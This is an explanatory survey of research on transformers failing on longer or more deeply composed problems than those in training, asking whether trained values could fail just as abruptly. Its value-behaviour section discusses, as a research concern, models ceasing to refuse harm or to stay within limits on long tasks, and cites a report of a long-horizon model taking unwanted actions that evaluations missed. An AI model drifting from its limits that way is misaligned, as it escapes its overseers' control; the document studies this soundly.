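# Length and compositional generalization failures in transformers, and whether they suggest that AI values could fail abruptly

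## What a generalization cliff is, and why it is raised about AI values

Length generalization is a model's ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new or deeper combinations of parts that the model learned separately. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, often lack both abilities, and they can fail suddenly. A transformer can be almost perfect up to the longest problems in its training data and almost useless on slightly longer ones. Researchers have documented this mainly on arithmetic, logic and other tasks with one checkable answer. Some people who work on AI safety ask whether a model's trained values, such as its refusal to help with harm, could fail just as suddenly.

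In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two whole numbers of up to five digits, and every model reached 100% accuracy on new sums of that size. On six-digit numbers, models with the simplest way of representing position got only 1.8% to 3.1% of sums right, and they got none right at ten digits or more. Memorization cannot explain the perfect scores on five-digit sums, because the first number in each training sum came from a fixed set of 5,000 out of 100,000 possible values. About 95% of the five-digit test sums therefore began with a number that had never been in that position during training. The models had learned something that worked for addition in general, but only for numbers of up to five digits.

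### Tokens, attention and position

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units into which a program first cuts the text. In a chatbot these are words and pieces of words; in the addition experiment they were single digits, operation signs and a blank for padding. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which moves information between positions. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, write it as follows:

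$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q z_i)^{\top}(W_K z_j)\big), \qquad b_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V z_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and training sets the numbers in the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The layer compares position $i$ with every position $j$ and gives each pair a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, with higher scores getting larger weights. The output $b_i$ is the weighted average of the vectors that $W_V$ produces from each position.

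Nothing in this formula depends on order. If someone shuffles the other tokens, the output at position $i$ stays the same. The sums 12 + 39 and 13 + 29 consist of the same five tokens, so attention alone could not tell them apart, although the answers are 51 and 42. (Models in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in chatbots, are a partial exception: they can pick up some sense of order unaided, as Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, note in their review of the subject.)

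Position encoding supplies the missing information. An absolute encoding adds a particular vector $p_i$ to the token in slot $i$. Jelassi and colleagues blame this method for the collapse at six digits, because the slot's vector blends into the digit's vector and the model has to learn the rules of addition separately for every slot. Their training data filled the unused slots with blanks, so the sixth slot had never held a digit before the test. A relative encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance $i-j$ between two tokens, so a rule about digits a certain distance apart can carry over to slots that training never filled. With relative encodings, the best of the same group's models still scored 98.3% at 15 digits. Another scheme, from *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), numbers each digit from the start of its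 own number.

### Ranges, tests and scores

The training range is the span of lengths or depths that the training data covers, one to five digits in the example. An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses kinds of examples that the training data lacked, which in this field are usually longer ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) distinguish generalization to new samples from generalization to new lengths and ask how they trade off. In their analysis, lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. A developer who sees perfect in-distribution scores has therefore measured only generalization to new samples.

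A generalization cliff can occur at a gap within the range of the training data, as well as beyond the longest example. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a model on one-digit and three-digit sums but no two-digit ones, and it could not add two-digit numbers.

Most of these experiments score answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right, so one wrong digit in a seven-digit answer makes it wrong. This suits arithmetic, where a nearly correct sum is of little use, but the score doesn't show how close the wrong answers were. If a model scores 2%, its wrong answers could be wrong in one digit or in all of them.

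Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad or chain of thought, before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Scratchpads often make a task easier to learn and let researchers see where an answer went wrong. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on sums of up to three digits with every step written out, and then gave it 8465 + 3541. The model copied the numbers as 846 and 351, wrote that each had three digits, and added them correctly to get 1197, when the correct answer was 12006. It could still do three-digit addition, but it had applied that skill to a different problem.

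A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, and Zhou and colleagues found that such models can agree inside the training range and disagree widely outside it. Careful comparisons therefore repeat each run with several seeds. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained two designs 20 times each, using paired seeds, the same batches of data and the same starting values for any parameters the designs had in common. The longest training examples had length 51. At length 511, one design averaged 60% and the other about 85%. Because so much was held equal, this gap is hard to attribute to chance.

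A generalization cliff is a drop in performance near the edge of the training range, or of the tested range, that is far steeper than the trend inside the range would predict. To look for one, a researcher scores a single trained model at each length inside the range, extends the trend slightly past the edge, and compares that forecast with the model's measured score. In the opening example, the trend is flat at 100%, so the forecast for six digits is close to 100%, but the measured score is about 2%.

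The definition mentions the tested range because an outside evaluator seldom knows what the training data contained. One of Jelassi and colleagues' models with a relative encoding scored 100% at 6 digits, 99.9% at 10 and 97.2% at 15. An evaluator who stopped there would have expected at least 80% at 20 digits, but the model scored 21.3%. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw a similar sudden fall at 50 digits and traced it to the input format. Blanks had separated the two numbers in every training example, but at the maximum length there was no room for any. A cliff can therefore occur at a point that has little to do with difficulty. The input format may also explain the drop at 20 digits, because Jelassi and colleagues padded their numbers too.

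What counts as "far steeper" is a matter of judgement, and so is how low a score must fall, since guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) rescales accuracy so that zero means chance. In one large group of its settings, where the training signal was the final outcome alone, scores at twice the training length lie between 0.00 and 0.04. Calling this a cliff also requires knowing the score within the training range, because a model that never learned the task would score near zero there too.

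### Three kinds of abruptness

The cliffs discussed here appear as a trained model is tested on harder inputs. Its weights are fixed, and only the length or depth of the problem varies. Neural networks also change suddenly in two other ways, and discussions of "abrupt" behaviour often conflate all three.

Grokking is abruptness along training time. Accuracy stays low for a long stretch of training and then jumps. Zhou and colleagues saw a jump of this kind when they trained models on addition with the digits in reverse order, units first, whereas the usual order gave slow and steady improvement. Emergent abilities are abruptness along model size: a larger model does something that smaller models of the same design could not. (Lee and colleagues also report jumps from 0 to 100% accuracy as the number of training examples grows, so the list could be longer.)

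Grokking and emergence are sudden gains that a developer can watch for while training a model or comparing model sizes. At a generalization cliff, a finished model's performance drops suddenly as inputs get harder, and nobody sees the drop until someone gives the model a long enough input.

The axes do affect one another. Longer training can weaken performance on long inputs even while the model stays good at short ones. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that, with the common training method that includes weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), extrapolation was best after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Model size is also a poor guide to performance on long inputs. Scaling laws forecast a model's average prediction error from its size and its data, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues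 that they fail to predict length generalization. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained four sizes of one model on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on 60-digit addition. The smallest, with 60 million parameters, got 0.4% right and the largest, with 3 billion, got 98.8%, but the model with 220 million parameters scored 86% and the one with 770 million only 44%.

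### Value behaviour

Value behaviour is what a model does where its trained values should guide it: refusing harm, keeping to instructions and limits, and pursuing its assigned goal. A chatbot asked how to make a nerve agent should decline, whether the request comes in the first message or the three-hundredth. A model working alone on a programming job, told to change files in one folder only, should still be staying inside that folder in its thirtieth hour. The term refers only to conduct, not to what, if anything, the model values inwardly. An evaluator can score conduct as the share of harmful requests refused or of jobs finished within the limit, and plot that score against the length of the conversation or job, just as one plots accuracy against the number of digits.

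If competence can hold up to the edge of the training range and then vanish, value behaviour might also hold across everything that developers test and fail suddenly beyond it. The wider worry about values failing in new conditions is older than most of the experiments above. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, responds to 2022 essays by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. Soares's worry differs from the addition results because he expects capabilities to carry over to new situations and alignment to fail, whereas in the experiments the capability fails.

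There is also a practical reason to ask. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it while staff built new evaluations and closer monitoring. According to the post, evaluations designed for models with shorter tasks may miss unwanted actions of this sort. The missed failures do not by themselves establish a cliff, because a short test would also miss behavior that worsened gradually over many hours.

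A second piece of OpenAI research, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, is relevant to distance from the training data in general, of which length is only one form. The researchers gave models an extra stage of training on documents that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly. The choice of documents affected results on tests close to that training. On ordinary chat tests, both groups scored alike, somewhat above models without the extra stage, and on tests of autonomous work neither group differed from those models at all. So the effect of one kind of value training can disappear with distance, but three sets of tests are too few to show whether it disappears gradually or all at once.

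Most of the clean cliffs come from small models that learned a single task. Lee and colleagues' standard model, for example, had 10.6 million parameters. Larger models can show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found near-perfect scores inside the training range and rapid decline outside it in language models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters, though they had tuned each model on one narrow task before the test. Whether a cliff appears also depends on the task. In experiments by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, models that learned to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers continued almost without error to 100, while models trained on addition did no better than chance on problems five tokens longer than their training data. Extrapolation to much longer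 inputs remains hard to achieve reliably even with careful tuning, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

A deployed assistant differs from all of these. It is trained on a large part of the written record and then on many kinds of conversation and task. For a trait such as refusing harm, it is hard to say where the training range ends or which dimension to measure it along. The claim that such a model would fail abruptly, as a ten-million-parameter adder does at the sixth digit, is an inference, and extending it from arithmetic to refusals requires a further inference.

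## Experiments that train on short problems and test on longer ones

Models differ in how they handle problems longer than those they were trained on. Some fail as soon as the problems exceed the training range, some get worse gradually, and some make occasional errors that don't begin at any clear length. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and better training methods have since removed some of these failures.

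### Addition and copying: immediate collapse

To make addition easier for their models, Nogueira and colleagues started with T5 language models already trained on ordinary text and labelled each digit with its place, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They then trained models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters on numbers of up to 15 digits. All three models scored zero on 20-digit numbers.

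After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, depending on when in training the researchers tested it. It therefore had some success at twice its training length, while the models in the first experiment had failed at lengths a third beyond theirs. Raising the number of training examples from 100,000 to 10 million did not change this range. The improvement came from longer examples rather than more of them, which fits the later analysis by Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn. The 3-billion-parameter model scored near-perfectly on 60-digit sums after training on numbers of up to 50 digits, so the test numbers were only ten digits longer than the longest in its training.

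On one of the longer sums, whose correct result had 61 digits, the 770-million-parameter model left ten digits out of the middle of its answer. It wrote the first 23 place labels in order, from 10e60 down to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27 and continued correctly to the units. Nogueira and colleagues saw similar jumps across model sizes and training ranges. Because the model continued to the last digit, this error doesn't fit an earlier explanation for such failures, that models learn where answers usually end and stop there.

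The order of the digits also mattered. After training on 50-digit numbers, the 220-million-parameter model scored 86% on 60-digit sums with digits in the usual order, but zero with the units first. This happened even though writing the units first should make addition easier, because each new digit then depends only on two digits and a carry. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that starting with the largest digit helps because the model has to determine the length of the answer before it writes anything else.

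They concluded that models did not seem able to learn rules of addition that hold at every length. Later work has raised the limit considerably but has not removed it. Using relative position encodings, Jelassi and colleagues trained models on 5-digit addition that could then add 15-digit numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues got from 40 digits in training to 100 in testing, though not in every run.

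Transformers can fail on longer inputs even when the task, unlike addition, involves no carrying or other arithmetic. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) tested very small transformers on copying a string of a's and b's, swapping the a's and b's, and writing the string backwards. A transformer with one or two layers can in principle do any of these at any length. The models were trained on 28,000 strings of 31 to 40 symbols. Errors rose as soon as the strings passed 40 symbols, and the error rate quickly approached 100%.

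When copying or swapping, the models produced mostly correct output but stopped too early. In a second version of the tasks, every answer had to continue with visible filler letters until it was 70 tokens long, so the full output was never longer than in training. The models still stopped copying at about the trained length and began writing filler. They had apparently learned how long a copy should be as well as how to copy. Reversal failed differently, with errors from the first symbols onwards. Exact-match scoring gives zero in both cases.

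### Parity, small programs and the effect of scale

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The string 0 1 1 0 1 has three 1s, so the correct answer is "odd". Updating the answer at each symbol from left to right gives even, odd, even, even, odd. Misreading any one symbol changes the count to two or four, and the answer to "even". A single misread symbol changes the answer however long the string is, whereas in a majority vote over 40 symbols it seldom changes the result. A second mistake makes the parity answer correct again, so a model that makes many mistakes ends up near 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

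Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA, an already trained language model, on parity alone. The training strings had 10 to 21 symbols and the test strings had 3 to 40. They did the same with short Python programs in which each line sets a variable to true or false, often based on earlier variables, and the model has to give the value set by the last line. The training programs had 3 to 8 lines, and the longest test programs had 19. On both tasks, accuracy outside the training range fell in much the same way at every model size. On the longer programs, the models did about as well as control models trained on programs with their lines shuffled. The control models could not have learned to follow a program step by step.

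Accuracy fell more abruptly in a variant of the parity experiment. Every string had 30 symbols, and only the number of 1s varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in testing. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Because the strings were all the same length, unfamiliar positions cannot explain the drop. Outside the range, the models tended to give one fixed answer to strings with many 1s and another to strings with few, so accuracy swung between zero and nearly 100% as the number of 1s rose one at a time. Anil and colleagues infer that the models counted all the 1s at once and converted the total into an answer, with no basis for converting totals that were missing from training.

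A model could also handle programs with more lines than any in its training data, provided that the longest chain of variables depending on one another was no longer than in training. An evaluator who measured length by counting lines would therefore have misjudged where the model starts to fail.

Fine-tuning models to write scratchpads did not solve the problem. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which they handled correctly in shorter strings. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the input without changing the model's weights, worked much better. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it, and showed a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA short examples that tracked the coin's state after each person's turn. Given three-step examples, the model could produce a correct 20-step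 solution, and its accuracy at that length was still well above chance.

Fine-tuning the same model on short coin problems, without solved examples in the input, improved its accuracy on short problems but lowered it on the longest. Fine-tuning with solved examples in the input prevented this drop on the coin task, but gave no clear advantage on the programs, which the original model had already handled poorly.

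The effect of scale therefore depended on the method. Under ordinary fine-tuning, a model more than 200 times larger extrapolated no better. Anil and colleagues report that larger models did better when the prompt included worked steps. Scale had a mixed effect in Nogueira and colleagues' addition experiments, where the largest model extrapolated best after training on 50 digits but scored zero, like the others, after training on 15.

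### Tasks that transformers can extend, and gradual decline

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest comparison, covering 20,910 models trained on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages, and the problems associated with them, by the kind of memory a machine needs to handle them. At the lowest level, the machine only has to remember which of a fixed number of states it is in. Parity, for example, needs two states, "odd" and "even". Reversing a string requires a stack, a store in which only the most recent item is accessible. Writing a string out twice or adding two binary numbers requires a tape on which the machine can reach every entry.

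Delétang and colleagues trained all models on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The transformers were small, with five layers. The score is the share of output symbols that were right, averaged over all the test lengths, so it is more lenient than exact match. A score of 90% or more counted as success. They ran each setting with ten random seeds and reported the best result, to find out whether a design could learn the task at all. Their appendix gives the averages. The table below compares transformers with the LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

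| Task | Correct output | Chance | Best transformer | Average transformer | Best LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Whether the first and last symbols match | 50% | 96.4% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Parity | Whether one symbol occurs an even number of times | 50% | 52.0% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Cycle navigation | Final position after moves around a ring of five places | 20% | 61.9% | 33.9% | 100% |
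| Reverse string | The string backwards | 50% | 62.3% | 56.1% | 60.9% |
| Duplicate string | The string twice | 50% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 57.6% |
| Binary addition | The sum of two binary numbers | 50% | 54.3% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| Bucket sort | The symbols in sorted order | 20% | 91.9% | 35.7% | 99.3% |

Transformers passed on two tasks, even pairs and sorting. A task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy was a poor guide to whether they would pass. They passed on sorting, which belongs to the highest level that Delétang and colleagues tested, but on parity, which belongs to the lowest, the best transformer did barely better than chance. The LSTM solved parity perfectly. Researchers have since looked for other ways to predict which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs, including one based on a small programming language called C-RASP.

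The gap between the best and average scores is also large. On sorting, the best transformer scored 91.9% and the average only 35.7%. A developer who trains one model should expect a score closer to the average. The way a model produces its answer can also change the results. The transformers in the table filled in all the output symbols at once. When Delétang and colleagues had transformers write one symbol at a time, as chatbots do, the models could duplicate strings perfectly but could no longer sort them.

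On the cycle navigation task, for example, accuracy falls gradually as the input gets longer. The model reads a list of moves (stay, one forward, one back) on a ring of five places and has to output the final position, starting from place 0. The solution is to count the forward and backward moves and subtract. Delétang and colleagues examined a trained transformer and found that it had learned something close to this. However, attention computes averages, so the model had the proportion of forward moves rather than the number. One extra forward move changes that proportion by 0.05 in a list of 20 moves, but by only 0.002 in a list of 500. As the lists grew, the internal states for the five possible answers moved closer together, until the model could no longer separate them.

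On this account, the differences already shrink within the training range and keep shrinking at the same rate from the 41st symbol on. A researcher could have predicted the decline by looking inside the model as it processed short lists, but might have missed it by looking only at the scores, because accuracy can stay near 100% until the differences become too small.

### Scattered errors

Some models fail with no clear boundary between the inputs they handle and the inputs they get wrong. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, studied a task that requires remembering one binary digit. The input is a series of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" (w) stores the digit, "ignore" (i) has no effect, and "read" (r) asks for the digit stored most recently. In the sequence w 0 i 1 i 0 r, the correct next digit is 0, because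 the only write instruction stored a 0.

Every training and test sequence was 512 tokens long, so length played no part. The training and test sets differed in how often each instruction occurred. In training, 80% of the freely chosen instructions were "ignore". One test set raised this to 98%, which puts long stretches of irrelevant material between a write and the read that depends on it. Another lowered it to 10%, which puts writes and reads close together. Any test sequence could have appeared in training, but some were extremely unlikely to. The chance that 100 instructions in a row are all "ignore" is about 2 in 10 billion at the training rate and about 13% at the 98% rate.

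Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of the standard model, which had 19 million parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 new sequences with the training mix, containing 26,508 read instructions. The standard model made no errors on these, though a few runs of other designs that had not learned the task properly did. On the unusual mixes, most answers were still right, but there were scattered errors over both short and long distances, and these varied greatly from one copy to another. A recurrent LSTM with only 133,000 parameters made no errors in any of 100 runs, despite far less training.

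Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a remedy. Some changes to the training method reduced the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably brought it to zero. Larger models were not consistently better. Training on a mixture that included the rare sequences worked best by a wide margin, and the researchers found no errors in 6 of 25 such runs.

Accuracy never plunges at a particular point in these results, so they do not fit the definition of a cliff. But they may be worse than a cliff for anyone who relies on testing. An evaluator who finds a cliff at 40 symbols can at least keep the model away from longer inputs. Here the model scores perfectly on thousands of ordinary cases, and its failures are spread thinly over cases that ordinary sampling almost never produces.

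### Control over the training range

In these experiments, researchers can change the training range and see whether the failure moves. When Zavoral and colleagues trained on strings of 21 to 30 symbols instead of 31 to 40, the errors shifted to match. Delétang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a stack to reverse strings, and varied the length of the longest training string. When that length was below ten symbols, the network failed on longer strings, and Delétang and colleagues suspect that it had memorized its training data. When trained on longer strings, it learned a method that also worked beyond the training lengths. These comparisons show that the choice of training lengths causes at least part of the failure, because the test problems are equally difficult in both conditions.

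Researchers don't have that control over a large model that has already been trained on a broad collection of text. Liu and colleagues turned their memory task into a story and tried it on several such models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats a banana or an apple, and the model has to say whether the light is on. Accuracy fell as the story grew longer, and larger models did better. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it is impossible to tell how closely such stories resemble the models' training data. Accuracy could have fallen because the longer stories went beyond the range covered in training, or simply because longer stories are harder to keep track of.

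Anil and colleagues' experiments are closer to current practice because LaMDA had broad training before they fine-tuned it. But the sharp drops in accuracy on longer problems appeared after fine-tuning on one narrow task, and the same family of models generalized to much longer parity problems when the researchers prompted them with worked examples instead of fine-tuning them. A sharp drop in a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about how the original model would handle a long input.

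## Experiments on new combinations and deeper chains of reasoning

A longer input does not always require more reasoning. Anil and colleagues' models handled programs with extra lines, as long as no chain of dependent variables was longer than in training. Other experiments leave length aside and change how a problem combines parts that appeared in training. They either arrange these parts in a new way with the usual number of steps, or chain together more steps than any training example contained.

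Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested new combinations and new chain lengths separately. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to six-letter strings, such as sorting the letters or shifting each letter one place along the alphabet. In one test, a model that had learned to sort and then shift might have to shift and then sort. In the other, the number of functions changed between training and testing. Models that wrote out the result of every function were nearly perfect on new arrangements of the same length. When the number of functions changed, they did well only if it stayed close to the number used in training. A benchmark that combines both kinds of test into one score cannot show which kind a model does worse on.

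### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It consists of about 21,000 simple commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. A person who can already "walk twice" and then learns the word "jump" can jump twice without further instruction. Lake and Baroni tested whether recurrent neural networks, rather than transformers, could do the same. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and the best network's score depended heavily on the division.

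| Training set | Test set | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and other verbs in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and other verbs in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The last two rows pose the same problem with different verbs. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that turning left appeared in many other training answers, because "walk left" also begins with a left turn, whereas jumping appeared only with the bare command "jump". When they added 8 different combinations containing "jump" to the training data, the score on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network's ability to recombine the word grew with the variety of examples, rather than appearing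 all at once, as it would if the network had discovered a rule. Even the network that succeeded on "turn left" made odd mistakes, such as carrying out "jump right and turn left twice" but failing on "jump right and turn left".

On the longer commands, the accuracy of the network design that did best overall dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Part of the problem was that networks ended their answers too early, which Zavoral and colleagues later also saw in transformers that copied strings. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length of each answer, the score of the design that did best on this test rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even with that help, its accuracy fell from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48.

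*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which some of the same researchers criticized their first design and tested only new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but still concluded that the networks had not learned to work compositionally.

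*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) extended these tests to transformers and a larger part of English. A model reads a sentence and translates it into a logical formula stating who did what. The training set deliberately omits certain kinds of sentences, and 21,000 test sentences are of those kinds. On new sentences of the kinds seen in training, the three network designs had average exact-match accuracies of 96% to 99%. On the omitted kinds, the averages were between 16% and 35%, and scores varied widely with the random seed.

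Some test sentences only used a known word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a verb when training had shown it only as a subject. Models did better on these than on sentences with new structures, where they scored at or near zero. *COGS* also tests nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences were nested 0 to 2 levels deep, and test sentences 3 to 12. The transformers scored 0% even at depths of 3 to 5, which people can follow.

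The apparent abrupt failure at depth 3 may partly reflect length, because deeper sentences also have longer formulas. Even on ordinary test sentences, the transformers got only 13% right when the formula was longer than 95 tokens, so some of the weakness was present inside the training range. In about 90% of the errors on deeper nesting, the model ended the formula too soon. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect the scores, which makes it doubtful that the benchmark measures an understanding of meaning. The better scores, on tests with known words in new roles, may reflect a more limited skill, since *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes those tests as a matter of learning to fill fixed templates.

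### Matching fragments of familiar problems

A model could get perfect scores inside its training range without having learned a general method. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used computation graphs to propose how this could happen. A computation graph shows each intermediate value in a calculation and the earlier values it depends on. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, keeps the 3 and carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins the 34 and the 3 to get 343. The longest chain of dependent operations here is multiply, carry, add, join, so the graph has a depth of four. Its width is roughly the number of values one must track at once.

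Dziri and colleagues tested transformers on three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered nearly every problem up to a certain size. Accuracy was high on held-out problems of the same sizes and fell sharply on larger ones. Models trained on scratchpads, which show each step of the solution, were near-perfect within the training range and failed completely on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs. The researchers also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, in case the model would grok the task, meaning that it would start to generalize late in training. One such run cost $50,000, and accuracy on larger problems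 did not improve.

Wrong answers were often partly right. To predict which parts a model might get right by a shortcut, Dziri and colleagues used a measure called relative information gain:

$$\mathrm{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is one part of the answer, $X$ is some part of the question, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if $X$ completely determines $Y$ and 0 if $X$ gives no information about $Y$. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the value is 1 when $Y$ is the product's last digit and $X$ is those two digits. For example, 7 × 9 and 7 × 49 both end in 3. The first digit of a product also correlates strongly with the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned these patterns and could produce a plausible beginning and end of the answer without working through the middle.

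Dziri and colleagues' broader claim is that models solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of a problem's computation graph to fragments they saw in training. To test this, they measured how often the partial calculations needed for each test problem had occurred in the training data. They attribute the models' correct answers partly to that exposure. The models could memorize single steps but failed to combine them into correct longer paths. If they are right, a model fails when test problems no longer share enough fragments with the training data, and the number of digits only roughly predicts where that happens.

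Pruthi and colleagues found a related kind of matching at the level of whole functions. Two different sequences of functions can amount to the same task. For example, sorting some letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it without sorting. The researchers took models that gave only final answers and tested them on new sequences of six functions. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence was equivalent to one in training, and 70% when all of them were. A model can therefore appear to handle new combinations when the task is equivalent to one from training.

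GPT-3 is far behind current models. Dziri and colleagues' clearest results also come from fine-tuning on a single task, and Anil and colleagues found that such fine-tuning can itself harm performance on longer problems. (Puzzle tests on later reasoning models, which write long scratchpads, raise separate questions about scoring.) The fragment account is more useful for explaining how perfect scores can mislead than for estimating what current models can do.

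### Training on some depths and testing on others

A model may fail a multi-step question because it cannot combine the facts, or because it doesn't reliably know them. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Composition Collapse*. They asked about the dates of historical events, such as which of several events happened between two others. They counted a question only if the model gave each fact consistently across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly by itself. The failure rate is the share of these questions that the model still got wrong.

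Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Depth here means the number of facts to combine, which is a looser meaning than in *Faith and Fate*. Ranking eight events, for example, requires eight dates but not eight steps that each depend on the last. The table gives the failure rates.

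| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4 and 6, more training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, more training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on depths 2 and 4 cut failures by 45 percentage points at depth 4, by about 20 at depth 6 and by only 7 at depth 8. The last two rows are the fairest test of whether the missing depth matters, because their training settings were the same. Adding depth-8 questions to the training halved the failure rate at that depth, from 71.9% to 36.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the limit depends on which depths the training covers and is not fixed by the model's design.

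The row without depth 8 is a less clear example of a cliff. Its failure rate rises by 8.5 points, then 19.4, then 44.0, so each increase is a little more than double the one before. Someone who noticed the acceleration up to depth 6 could have forecast the result at depth 8 quite closely, although three increases are too few to establish a pattern.

The samples were also small. Only 37 questions at depth 8 passed the checks for the original model, so an improvement of 7 points amounts to two or three questions. The paper gives a failure rate of 52.4% at depth 6 for the model trained on depths 2, 4 and 6, but elsewhere gives 58.2%. The automatic grader accepted only just over half of the answers that a human annotator judged correct, which inflates the failure rates.

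The models seem to have trained on the same questions used to test them, which may be a more serious problem. The run that covered all four depths used 300 training questions, and the benchmark has exactly 300 questions at those depths. The counts for the other runs match in the same way. If the models did train on the test questions, the low failure rates at trained depths could partly reflect remembered answers, and the improvement from adding depth 8 would be weaker evidence of better reasoning. The results at depths missing from training would be less affected.

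All of these models had to answer after at most four sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let another model, Qwen3-8B, write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, its failure rate no longer rose with depth. It was 28.6% at depth 4, 18.8% at depth 6 and 23.1% at depth 8. With the short format, the rate had risen from 56.8% to 92.3% over the same depths. The samples are again very small.

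This seems to conflict with *Faith and Fate*, where worked steps did not help on deeper problems. The difference may come from how a model learns to use the steps. Yu and colleagues also trained the Qwen2.5 model to imitate written reasoning at depths 2 and 4, and its failure rate at depth 4 rose from 69.8% to 76.9%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions lowered the failure rate to 24.5%.

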